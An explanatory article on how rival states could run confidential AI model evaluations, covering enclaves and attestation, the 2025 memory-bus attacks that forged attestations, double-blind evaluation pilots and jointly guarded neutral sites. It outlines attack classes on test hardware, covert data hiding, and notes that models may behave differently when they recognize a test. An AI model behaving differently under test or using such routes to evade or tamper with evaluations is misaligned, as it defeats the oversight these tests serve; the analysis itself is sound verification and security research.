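# Joint custody and neutral sites for hardware used in AI evaluations between rival states

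## What a confidential test between rival states needs, and who could tamper with it

Joint custody and neutral sites are two proposed ways of guarding the computers on which one state would test a rival state's AI model. Under joint custody, neither state can reach the hardware unless the other is present or consents. A neutral site is a facility in a third country that is not closely aligned with either. Both proposals address the risk that someone with sole access to the machines could attack them to steal the model or the test questions, or to falsify the result. No government has announced such a site for AI, so the evidence on how well one would work comes from paper designs, laboratory attacks on chips and arms control practice.

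### One rack and two secrets

Suppose state A owns an AI model, and state B suspects that the model could help someone break into a power grid. B has written questions to test this but will not show them to A, and A will not hand over its model. They agree to load the model and the questions onto one rack of accelerators, the specialized chips that run large models. A program then gives the model the questions, and the states take away only a score. A is the model owner and B is the evaluating state; much of the literature calls them the prover and the verifier.

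A is mainly concerned about the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A also has to watch the answers, because a rival who collects enough of them can train an imitation, a practice called distillation. B could therefore gain something even from a test that follows the rules, if there are many questions and the full answers leave the test site. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). China called the accusation groundless.

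A model's owner has a reason to steal B's questions, because it could use them to train the model to pass. The questions may also reveal what B knows. An American executive order of June 2026 began to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, the benchmark is to stay secret because its thresholds could reveal something about offensive and defensive cyber operations. A government that keeps its questions from the public for that reason is very unlikely to show them to a rival.

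The score also has to be accurate, and either state could interfere with it. A could load a less dangerous model than the one it actually uses and get a clean result. B could corrupt the run so that a harmless model fails, then use the failure in a negotiation. Either could wreck a test that was going badly and blame the equipment.

An egress limit, which caps how much information may leave the site, protects A's weights well but B's questions poorly, because the weights are so much larger. Suppose the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, and the only wire out of the room carries 1,000 bits per second. Sending the weights would take about 250 years, while sending a thousand questions of 500 characters each would take a little over an hour. The limit doesn't protect the score at all, since changing one bit can turn a fail into a pass. It also protects the weights only if the wire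 is the only way out, and a person could carry the whole model out on a pocket-sized storage drive.

### How the chip keeps a secret from its operator

Cryptography could in principle remove the need to guard the hardware, but it is too slow. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and show the other a result it can verify, and nothing else. Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. But one such technique, the zero-knowledge proof, slows computation by several orders of magnitude, according to Gloria Z (2026) in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. If the slowdown were a factor of a thousand, a one-day test would take nearly three years.

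Hence the interest in enclaves, also called trusted execution environments. An enclave is a part of a computer that the chip isolates and encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it. On an ordinary server the operator's control software can read whatever a customer runs. With an enclave, the test between A and B would go roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip, a different one every time, and issues a certificate that ties the key to that chip.
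2. When the rack starts up, the chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads. The fingerprint, called a hash, changes if even one bit of the software changes. The chip adds each hash to a running record.
3. The chip generates an encryption key and holds it in registers that no software can read. Data is legible inside the processor, but everything the processor sends to the separate memory chips goes out scrambled.
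4. The chip signs a report of what it has recorded. This signed statement is the attestation. A and B each check that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, and that the hash matches the test program they both read beforehand.
5. Only now do the secrets go in: the weights from A and the questions from B, each through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

Accelerators make this harder because they have their own processors and memory. Nvidia's H100 has a mode that provides its own attestation and can encrypt the link to the main processor. But the largest models do not fit into a single enclave, so in practice A and B would have to check many attestations, one for each device that handles the weights or the questions.

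Confidentiality can fail even if nobody breaks the chip. Memory encryption hides the content of the traffic but not the pattern of reads and writes. The software matters just as much because, as Gloria Z points out, a program that sends its data to another server destroys confidentiality even when the encryption is intact. A cloud customer usually wrote the program and only wants proof that it is running unaltered. In the test, at least one of the two states did not write the program, so that state has to read every line before the attestation is useful to it.

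These steps rest on a deeper assumption about who can get physical access to the hardware. Chip makers developed these features largely for cloud computing, where the customer fears the operator's privileged software. An attestation shows A and B what is running, but it is much weaker evidence about who has handled the machine. Step 3 protects the data only if nobody can usefully read or alter the traffic on the wires between processor and memory, where an attacker would put a small circuit called an interposer. Step 1 assumes that no one copied the key at the factory or extracted it from the chip later. The certificate in step 4 comes from a company, which answers to some government. If that government is A's, B is relying on A's industry to certify A's honesty. Gloria Z, who is generally hopeful about enclaves, considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware their biggest problem.

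### Who is in the building

The hardware's location creates two more roles, the host state and the site operator. The host state is the state where the hardware is located, so its police, courts and intelligence services are the ones nearby. The site operator runs the building's power, cooling, network and maintenance, so it has routine reasons to be near the machines. One party can hold several roles.

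| Where the rack stands | Host state | Site operator | Who could most easily get time alone with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own data center | A | A, or a company under its law | A |
| A government laboratory in B | B | B | B |
| A commercial data center in a third country | The third country | A cloud company, perhaps based in A or B | The company's staff, and any government that can compel them |
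| A neutral site under joint custody | The third country | A contractor that A and B both accept | Nobody, if the guards from both states do their work |

If the rack is in A's own data center, A owns the model, hosts the rack and operates it. A can then hardly lose its weights, but B has almost no protection for its questions or the score. Moving the rack to B puts A's weights at risk instead. In a commercial data center abroad, the host country may matter less than the operator's home government, which can pressure the company without sending anyone across a border.

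### Four classes of attack

What custody can change is when and from where an attacker gets at the rack, so it makes sense to sort attacks that way.

An attacker can alter the hardware before it reaches the site. Chips, boards, cables and power supplies pass through factories, warehouses and customs, and a component planted along the way could falsify an attestation or open a covert channel, a hidden route for sending information out. Guards at the site can't prevent this, so the hardware needs a chain of custody, a documented and guarded path from the maker to the rack. The state where the makers are located has the best chance of corrupting that chain.

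An attacker with physical access to the machine could open a case, fit an interposer, swap a board, or remove a drive after the test. The attacker would need time near the rack, preferably alone. Joint custody addresses this danger more directly than any other, using a two-person rule that pairs someone from each state and tamper-evident seals, which show that someone has opened a case but don't prevent it.

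Someone can listen from outside without entering. Computing has physical effects, such as power draw, radio emission, heat, sound and timing, which can leak information through what engineers call side channels. A sensor on the power feed or behind a wall may leave nothing for an inspector to find. B's questions are much smaller than the model's weights, so a leak far too slow to carry a trillion weights might still carry some of the questions.

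The fourth class of tampering is interfering with the power or cooling. A chip makes errors when its voltage or temperature goes outside its limits, and an attacker who can time those errors may get past the chip's protections or spoil the score. This is called fault injection. A cruder attack is to cut the power when the test is going badly for the attacker. The site operator controls the electricity and cooling, so it may be able to do either from another part of the building.

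A serious attacker would combine these attacks, for instance by planting a part before delivery that later leaks information through the power line. Guards from both states at the door protect mainly against attacks that require someone to handle the hardware in the room. A neutral site changes the host and operator, and so who is best placed to eavesdrop or tamper with the power supply, but it does not change the risk of tampering at the factory.

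### Where governments stood in late 2026

The obvious candidates for A and B are the United States and China, in either order. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both agreements under one of its eight items, none of which concerns verification or a shared facility. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that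 an alert system does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgment of shared vulnerabilities. A state would need considerably more than that acknowledgment to put its best model on the same hardware as a rival's test questions.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But that same week, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities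 rent computing power. A neutral site equipped with American accelerators and used by Chinese engineers would probably need an exemption from such rules.

It is also unclear which office would bring the questions. Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results, and it expects layers of technical channels rather than a single treaty. Part of the example already exists inside one country. Since April 2024, the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting, but there the model owner and the evaluator are subject to the same law.

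No government has publicly proposed a joint site. The closest recent policy proposal comes from the American think tank IFP, which in August 2026 recommended that a consortium of US government and industry coordinate the construction of a "fully verifiable data center" and that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The data center would be a national project with no foreign guards.

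On November 24 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve US, Chinese and other authors. They ask how governments could turn AI safety goals into concrete claims that another country can check, and discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, the first relies on people and institutions that inspect, the second on mathematical or cryptographic evidence, and the third on the hardware and the facilities around it. A and B's rack would need some of each. The abstract does not propose a joint site, and Shih and colleagues caution there that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

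### Four views on where the rack should stand

Some people think the test hardware can be located anywhere if its chips have good enough enclaves and attestation. Others want it in a data center in a neutral third country, with guards from both states. A third group would keep it on one state's own territory and divide control of the equipment. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design along these lines, in which confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. A fourth group would leave the model with its owner throughout and limit the test to what the evaluating state can learn under that arrangement.

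## The view that the chip protects itself wherever it stands

The simplest view is that it hardly matters where the rack stands. If the enclave works, whoever owns the building sees only encrypted data. A and B could then rent a machine in an ordinary data center and do without the treaty site, the host state and the guards. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave separates who runs the chip from who secures it and from who controls the data.

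Enclaves also slow a model only slightly. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that enclave protection on Nvidia's accelerators adds about 5 to 7 percent to a model's running time in ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services, so they have an interest in a low number, but other published figures are similar. A day-long test would take less than two extra hours, whereas a zero-knowledge proof might take years. Progress also doesn't depend on diplomats. Apple, WhatsApp and Google have designed private AI products around enclaves, and Gloria Z argues that this gives companies a commercial reason to solve many of the problems a treaty verifier would face.

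### The double-blind tests of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with the same two secrets as A and B's. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outsiders evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. Flash-Lite is a small model and was well behind Google's best by then, but its weights were secret. In a 2024 rehearsal, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions. Once the model and questions were in the enclave, the run took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

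AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI systems, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part as evaluators in 2026, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, from a reserve held by the benchmark consortium MLCommons. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological hazards, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute, a government body testing a foreign company's model, brought its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, which collects each side's code and data and runs nothing until both sides approve. Google supplied the model, the software that runs it and the machine.

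Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, give the technical account. Their procedure goes like this:

1. The two sides agree on a test, and one of them launches the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
2. Each side requests the enclave's attestation and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock model or mock questions for the other to practice on.
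4. Each side uploads its real secrets and its code. It may black out parts of the code. The enclave then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves the run.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they chose in advance.

Step 4 deals with the fact that the software for running a frontier model is itself a trade secret. A could hide the valuable parts from B and still show that they can't leak B's questions. But the pilot did not get that far. Making Gemini run entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

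Google could not see the questions or answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights. AVERI decrypted the answers for its staff to grade, so it obtained the model's full answers as well as a score. That is harmless between partners, but A would have to worry about a rival using the answers for distillation. The procedure also has no step to confirm that the weights in the enclave are the ones Google's customers use, so a dishonest A could still submit a tamer model.

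The machine was a Google Cloud server with one Nvidia H100 accelerator and an Intel host processor, which protected its memory with an Intel feature called TDX. Google owned the model and also had physical possession of the hardware, which is equivalent to the rack standing in A's own data center. The weights never left Google's custody, so opening the server would have put only the evaluators' questions at risk. The pilot shows that two organizations can agree on code, load real secrets and get a result, but it did not test whether the questions would stay secret from an operator determined to steal them.

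### Looking inside the model

Testing a model only through questions and answers may not be enough for long. A model can behave differently when it recognizes a test, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to counter this. Such access is harder for A to accept, because a model's internal signals can reveal more about how it works than its answers do.

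Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system for this kind of access. The design, described in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026), puts the model in an enclave. It adds a standard interface, through which the evaluator can request analytical signals but never the raw weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much anyone could extract. Its three versions distribute trust among the parties differently. Tlaie Boria rates the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

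Pour Demain has since tried part of the design with Tinfoil, running GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 accelerators. An open-source tool from the UK institute copied the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. With the tool attached, enclave protection added 33 to 38 percent to the running time. McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute nearly all of the increase to the link between host processor and accelerator. The accelerator computes at close to full speed in an enclave, but every exchange with the host must be encrypted, and the tool forces many more exchanges.

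Even at 38 percent, a day-long test would take about nine extra hours, a delay A and B could easily accept. The trial also used a model far too large to fit on the Google pilot's single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Frontier models have passed a trillion parameters, and Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next step. In their experience, the legal agreements and the code review, rather than the hardware, are now the slow part. Rival governments would probably need longer for both than Google and AVERI did.

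### What the memory attacks of 2025 broke

In the autumn of 2025, two university teams published three attacks on enclaves, each using an interposer. A team at KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and then extended it into TEE.fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the extended attack. DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer standards for server memory, and SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are chipmakers' names for their enclave features.

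| Attack | Memory and processors | What the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4; Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Limited access to the motherboard; a device costing under 50 euros | Access to protected memory, including the power to corrupt it |
| WireTap | DDR4; Intel SGX | Access to the server for under 45 minutes; equipment under $1,000 | A key for signing false attestations |
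| TEE.fail | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to the server and control of its operating system; equipment under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines; signing keys from inside an AMD enclave |

The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven (2025), and the WireTap figures come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The essay says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, while the report Schneier quotes calls it a three-minute attack. Earlier research had priced this kind of equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues bought theirs second-hand and say a hobbyist could do the same. A site operator normally already has the required control of the operating system.

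All three attacks exploit the processor's deterministic memory encryption. The same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text, so an attacker can learn from repetitions without the encryption key. An older version of SGX, for desktop computers, resisted this by varying the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this variation so that SGX could cover a terabyte on servers.

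A stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen page of memory because it can be used anywhere. The attacker can open a server at home, extract its key, and then sign a statement that some other, unprotected computer is a genuine enclave. Chuang and colleagues extended this attack to accelerators. They presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, passed the check, and ran the workload with no enclave protection. They did not have to break the Nvidia chip, because they forged the host processor's statement and nothing reliable tied the accelerator's statement to the machine in question. In A and B's test, A would verify a valid signature and then release its weights to a computer whose operator could read everything.

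The chip makers do not dispute the results. They say that physical attacks are someone else's problem:

- Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". The notice covers the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and Xeon 6.
- AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, since "physical vector attacks are out of scope".
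- NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists "side channels, or physical attack" among the things its protection does not cover. It adds that the platform operator can still power the machine off.

This is a reasonable position for a company whose customers rent servers from a cloud provider and rely on that provider to physically secure them. It is a poor fit for customers such as A and B, who use enclaves because they don't trust the operator. The evaluators in the Google pilot were nominally in the same position. Trask and colleagues write that the guarantees fail only if the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer collude, and that a provider who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data. The TEE.fail attack contradicts both statements for the family of Intel processors that the pilot used, because an operator could carry it out alone.

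No repair for existing chips is in sight. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change how its processors encrypt memory, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Today's server chips also fall short of a standard that model owners cite. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, reports that the research organization RAND strongly recommends enclaves for protecting weights from the most capable states, provided the enclaves include protection against physical attack.

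Defenders of the chip reasonably reply that an attacker needs physical access to it. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, and points out that fitting an interposer there would involve a chain of people, any of whom might talk. The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. The locks and the enclave together are probably enough to stop a thief or a curious technician. They protect much less against the operator, or a government that can give the operator orders, because the guards then work for the attacker. Gloria Z, who wants enclaves to succeed, calls key extraction from the memory wires "relatively low-hanging fruit" between treaty parties.

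### Why the accelerator's own memory is harder to tap

During the test the weights are mostly held in a different kind of memory, high-bandwidth memory, which none of the three attacks touched. It is stacked inside the same sealed package as the accelerator's processor, so there is no slot to fit a device into and no exposed wiring to probe. *BOLT* (2025) describes direct snooping or tampering there as extremely difficult. An attacker would have to open the package, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, warns of a high chance of destroying the chip in the attempt.

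However, only the chip's package protects the weights from physical probing. Inside it the weights are unencrypted because, as *CloakLM* (2026) explains, the accelerator reads them on every pass and encryption would slow it too much. The chip controls which software may read them, but someone who got a probe inside would have no encryption to defeat. A state with a good laboratory and several chips to ruin might eventually get through the package. But the attempt would take far longer than a few minutes and would probably destroy the accelerator, so it is a bad way to attack a rack that anyone is watching.

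The larger problem is the host processor. Nvidia's protection depends on an enclave there, and Gu and colleagues note that this enclave holds all the sensitive code and data before the accelerator receives any of it. In today's design, A's weights and B's questions therefore both pass through a machine with ordinary plug-in memory modules. Anyone who compromises the host enclave also undermines the accelerator's protection, however well the accelerator's package is sealed.

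Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a different design, in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights and inputs, and the host passes along data it cannot read. This would remove the easiest place to tap. But an attacker could still measure the accelerator's radio emissions and power draw or disturb its voltage, and A and B would still have to trust the accelerator's manufacturer.

### What the chip still needs from a guard

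*TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for keeping test questions away from model owners, treats a trusted third-party host and an enclave as two alternative ways to do it. Since the 2025 attacks, the enclave has needed a trusted host too. The newest countermeasures therefore leave the memory encryption as it is and are meant to prove who has the machine.

In Sakurai's scheme, the organization that manages a server signs a certificate for the processor's unique identity number. A remote user checks that the number in the attestation matches the certificate. The check takes about five milliseconds, and the prototype covers Intel, AMD and Arm designs. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one intended for cloud companies. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm where particular processors are. These schemes stop an attacker from passing off a machine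 in a basement as one in a guarded data center. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines, and leaves it responsible for keeping intruders out.

This only partly solves the problem for A and B. If the certificate shows that a company under A's law has the server, it confirms B's fear. But the scheme allows any organization to issue certificates, so each state could sign for every processor in a rack that both guard. Neither would then release its secrets to a chip that lacked the other's signature.

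The signatures would be only as reliable as the guarding of the hardware, which has to start early. Suppose A had one of the listed processors to itself for an hour before delivery and extracted its key. The processor could then sit untouched in the guarded room while A used the stolen key to impersonate it from somewhere else, and the identity number would match. Extracting a key doesn't always require an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. For Intel's chips, a partial remedy is a factory reset, which gives the platform a new identity and invalidates old endorsements. A and B could carry out the reset together when the hardware arrives and certify only the new identity. The Ritual engineer knew of no equivalent ownership scheme for AMD's enclaves.

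Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that treaty hardware should aim for evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than for a machine that nobody can tamper with. That would protect B's interest in the score fairly well, since the two states can throw out a suspect result and run the test again. It would protect A's weights and B's questions poorly, because finding a broken seal the next morning does not undo a theft. The guards therefore have to prevent access, not just record it, while these secrets are in the machine. An unaccompanied maintenance visit of 15 minutes could be long enough for an attack.

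## The view that tests belong on neutral ground guarded by both states

If the chip needs guards, A and B have to agree on who employs them, and neither would accept guards who answer only to the other. Supporters of a neutral site want both states to guard the rack together, in a country close to neither. Harack, Trager and colleagues give the fullest account in *Verification for International AI Governance*, written in 2025 for an AI governance group at Oxford. They describe a "neutral mutually verified data center" that A and B would build, maintain and secure together. It would run computations on secrets that neither side could read.

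The site would still use enclaves, with guards around them. Before the memory attacks of autumn 2025, the Oxford report had warned that a great power with unrestricted physical access could undermine any protection built into hardware. The attacks therefore weakened this view less than the view that the rack can be kept anywhere.

### Two meanings of "neutral"

The site is neutral in two senses. Rival states A and B both inspect and monitor it, and in normal operation nothing goes in or out unless both agree. The land outside the fence belongs to a state that is not strongly aligned with A or B.

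Harack and colleagues want sensitive tests held on neutral ground, at sites both states control. A and B could jointly guard a building in A's capital, much as states guard their embassies abroad, but the location would not be neutral. A data center in a third country would be on neutral ground, but if a cloud company ran it alone, the two states would not control it. Joint control keeps either state from being alone with the rack. The choice of host country matters because the host can limit which people and equipment reach the site and can listen for signals coming out of it.

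They are less clear about who would run the site day to day. Their definition puts it under a neutral institution, such as a third state or an international body, but also gives states A and B physical control. Presumably the institution would operate the building and each state would have a veto. Deciding who speaks for a state could also be difficult. Asia Society lists nine American bodies that could contribute to governing frontier AI, from the NSA to the State Department.

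### Inspecting the building and watching it

A new building would be easier to trust than an old one, since A and B would have to check all of an existing structure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and others, explains how the International Atomic Energy Agency compares a new nuclear facility with its declared design, partly through visits during construction, to rule out hidden rooms or piping. The paper proposes using this method to look for secret computers in national data centers. At a neutral site, inspectors could make the same visits to look for a cable or sensor that one state had buried in a wall.

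The site should also be away from anything else secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centers off military installations, where inspectors might see things they shouldn't. It also recommends keeping other computing out of the building, because an inspector learns little from monitoring the power draw if unrelated machines share the supply. A dedicated test site would meet both conditions easily.

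Once the rack is in place, inspectors from both states would check what each machine is and how it connects to the others. Harack and colleagues expect this work to be intensive at first. Later, inspectors would return for random checks, challenges raised by either state, and machine replacements. AI chips fail often, so maintenance alone could require regular visits. Between visits, cameras, infrared and acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers would monitor the site. These sensors are meant to detect someone touching a rack without picking up what the chips are computing.

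Inspectors, however, can't fully check the inside of a chip. A leading processor has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the known ways of mapping all of them destroy the chip. Joint guards could confirm that nobody had altered a processor since it arrived, but not what the factory had put in it.

### Four ways to build the perimeter

The perimeter is the boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed. Harack and colleagues describe four versions. All four assume that inspectors have already ruled out other ways to communicate and that guards control who enters.

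| Perimeter | How data crosses it | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The site has no link to the outside. Couriers bring encrypted files, and the keys travel separately. | Sound, radio signals and people can still carry information, and remote monitoring is difficult. |
| Network verification | Inspected devices at the gateway create a record of all traffic, which the states can check later. | A sender can disguise data as something harmless. |
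| Cryptographic boundary | The gateway encrypts everything that leaves, using one key from A and one from B. | Someone who tampers with the gateway could defeat it. |
| Both of the last two | The gateway records the traffic and encrypts it with both keys. | It needs more equipment that both states have to inspect. |

Network devices can also surround each group of machines inside the building, so that an attacker would have to defeat at least two devices. Even then, a program could hide stolen data in the last digits of timestamps or other numbers, which an inspector would normally take for noise. With double encryption, state A could take a copy of an encrypted output file but would still need B's key to read it. A neutral party could hold a third key.

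The air gap looks like the natural choice for A and B's test because they would test a model only occasionally, they could wait a few days for the answer, and the answer is very small. Couriers can also lock a decryption key so that only one machine in the building can use it, which makes a stolen bag useless unless the thief has also broken into that machine.

### One test from start to finish

The Oxford design involves two data centers, because a neutral site cannot tell by itself whether A has brought its real model. Google's pilot with AVERI had the same gap. The remedy is a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from a file. The string does not reveal the file, but A cannot later pass off a different file as the one that produced it. Applied to A and B, with an air gap, a test would go roughly like this:

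1. B's inspectors check the hardware in A's own data center. While A runs its model there, the hardware produces a commitment to the weights and sends it to B.
2. A and B read the test program. B keeps its questions hidden, and A may hide parts of its software, but each can ask to run checks on what the other has hidden.
3. Couriers bring the encrypted weights and questions to the neutral site. Guards from both states agree to let the drives in.
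4. An enclave on the rack decrypts the weights and computes the commitment again. If the two strings match, this is the model that A was running at home.
5. The program puts B's questions to the model and compares the score with a threshold that A and B set beforehand.
6. A pass or a fail leaves the building, and both states receive it.
7. The site deletes the weights, questions and answers in a way that both states can check.

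Step 1 is the most demanding for A, which must admit B's inspectors to a data center on its own territory and accept monitoring there afterwards. This is much of what a neutral site might seem to let A avoid. If A refuses, the site can still protect both secrets and produce an accurate score, but B learns only about the model that A chose to send.

The design is harder to apply to models that use outside tools. Harack and colleagues concede that it cannot by itself verify a computation that involves the internet, since a connection lets data in and out. A realistic hacking test gives the model a network to attack, so to answer its question about the power grid, B would have to build an imitation grid inside the perimeter, along with any tools the model needs.

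### A one-bit result, and the people who might give it

A pass or fail verdict is one bit. B's thousand questions come to about four million bits, so an honest verdict reveals almost nothing about them.

Even a one-bit test result can be valuable to a rival that chooses the question. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test for whether a model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern. The answer could expose a weakness in A's military, and B might label the test a safety check. A therefore needs some way to check B's hidden questions, and B needs assurance that the check won't let A read them, which could lead to an endless series of further checks. Harack and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, but they suggest using publicly available checks or letting reviewers from neutral states see more than either rival can. A can also refuse a test, though refusing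 a reasonable one would look like an admission.

The one-bit rule comes from their plan for human assessors, who would step in when the automated result is unclear or B disputes it. An assessor would work inside the site, see only the material A had agreed to show, and send both states a single bit for each judgment. The signal could be as crude as a flag visible from far outside the building.

Human assessors would be useful for grading a model's answers. In the Google pilot, AVERI took the answers away to grade them, but a rival that did this could use them to distill the model. At a neutral site, assessors would grade the answers there, and only their verdict would leave. They would be less useful for examining the weights, since nobody can learn much from a trillion numbers except through software.

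Assessors will remember what they learn at the site, even if its computers are wiped. Milder safeguards include barring assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, they might live and work in isolation for years, under A's supervision. Harack and colleagues think such isolation is unworkable in most cases but would keep it for a dispute that might otherwise end the agreement. Microsoft and Huawei have set less restrictive precedents by letting governments read their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

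### Why put it in a third country

The main argument for neutral ground is that a third country offers a compromise when the two states bargain over location. Each state trusts hardware on its own territory more, so moving it to A's territory reassures A and alarms B. The argument is strongest when both states have a lot to lose. For example, Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. By contrast, if B is only checking a secret military model against fairly ordinary rules, A has much more at stake, and B might reasonably let the test happen on A's territory.

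Another argument is that keeping hardware abroad discourages states from leaving the agreement, because a state that leaves may lose the machines. Harack and colleagues imagine rivals gradually moving more of their computing to neutral territory, in step with each other, so that the agreement becomes harder to abandon. This does little for a site that only runs tests, because no great power would stay in a treaty to save one rack. Nvidia's rack-sized machine holds 72 accelerators, while the Oxford team estimated that the world had a few million leading AI chips in 2025.

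Delaying a new model would put more pressure on A. In one variant of the design, A's data center encrypts a newly trained model with a key from each state, and A can't use the model until it passes its tests at the neutral site and B hands over its key. If the agreement collapsed before then, A might have to train the model again. B could also withhold its key to slow a competitor. A would probably accept that risk only if it had the same power over B's models.

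Harack and colleagues think a test site would give its host little leverage, even though the host could threaten to close it, and that having several sites in different countries would leave each host with even less. A second site could also repeat a disputed test. They illustrate the value of independent safeguards with a cheat who has a 20 percent chance of beating one safeguard and a 5 percent chance of beating another, and so a 1 percent chance of beating both.

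That calculation holds for the score but not for the secrecy of the weights, because a thief needs to succeed only once. If each site had a 5 percent chance of losing the weights, testing at three of them would raise the chance of a theft to about 14 percent. A and B would do better to keep several sites ready and test each model at one, using another only if they disagree about the result. None of this stops a host from seizing a building or spying on it.

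### What other proposals say about custody

Few other proposals go into this much detail about who holds the hardware. Several rely on inspectors who visit machines that stay with their owner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an international agency that would try out audits and inspections of data centers only in a late phase, limit them to the largest clusters, and try to protect trade secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by whether a state can use them alone, needs access for inspectors, or needs an agreement about hardware. It warns that states may find on-site inspections intrusive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large-scale training and dangerous research, not to test finished models.

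American policy proposals from 2026 are more modest. In May, a piece from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. It noted that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for these risks, with results that an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his company's. Either country could therefore take B's role. A July piece from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested sharing approaches to testing through official talks and, for less sensitive subjects, unofficial ones. Sharing methods avoids the custody problem because each state can test its own models at home, but each must still trust the results its rival reports.

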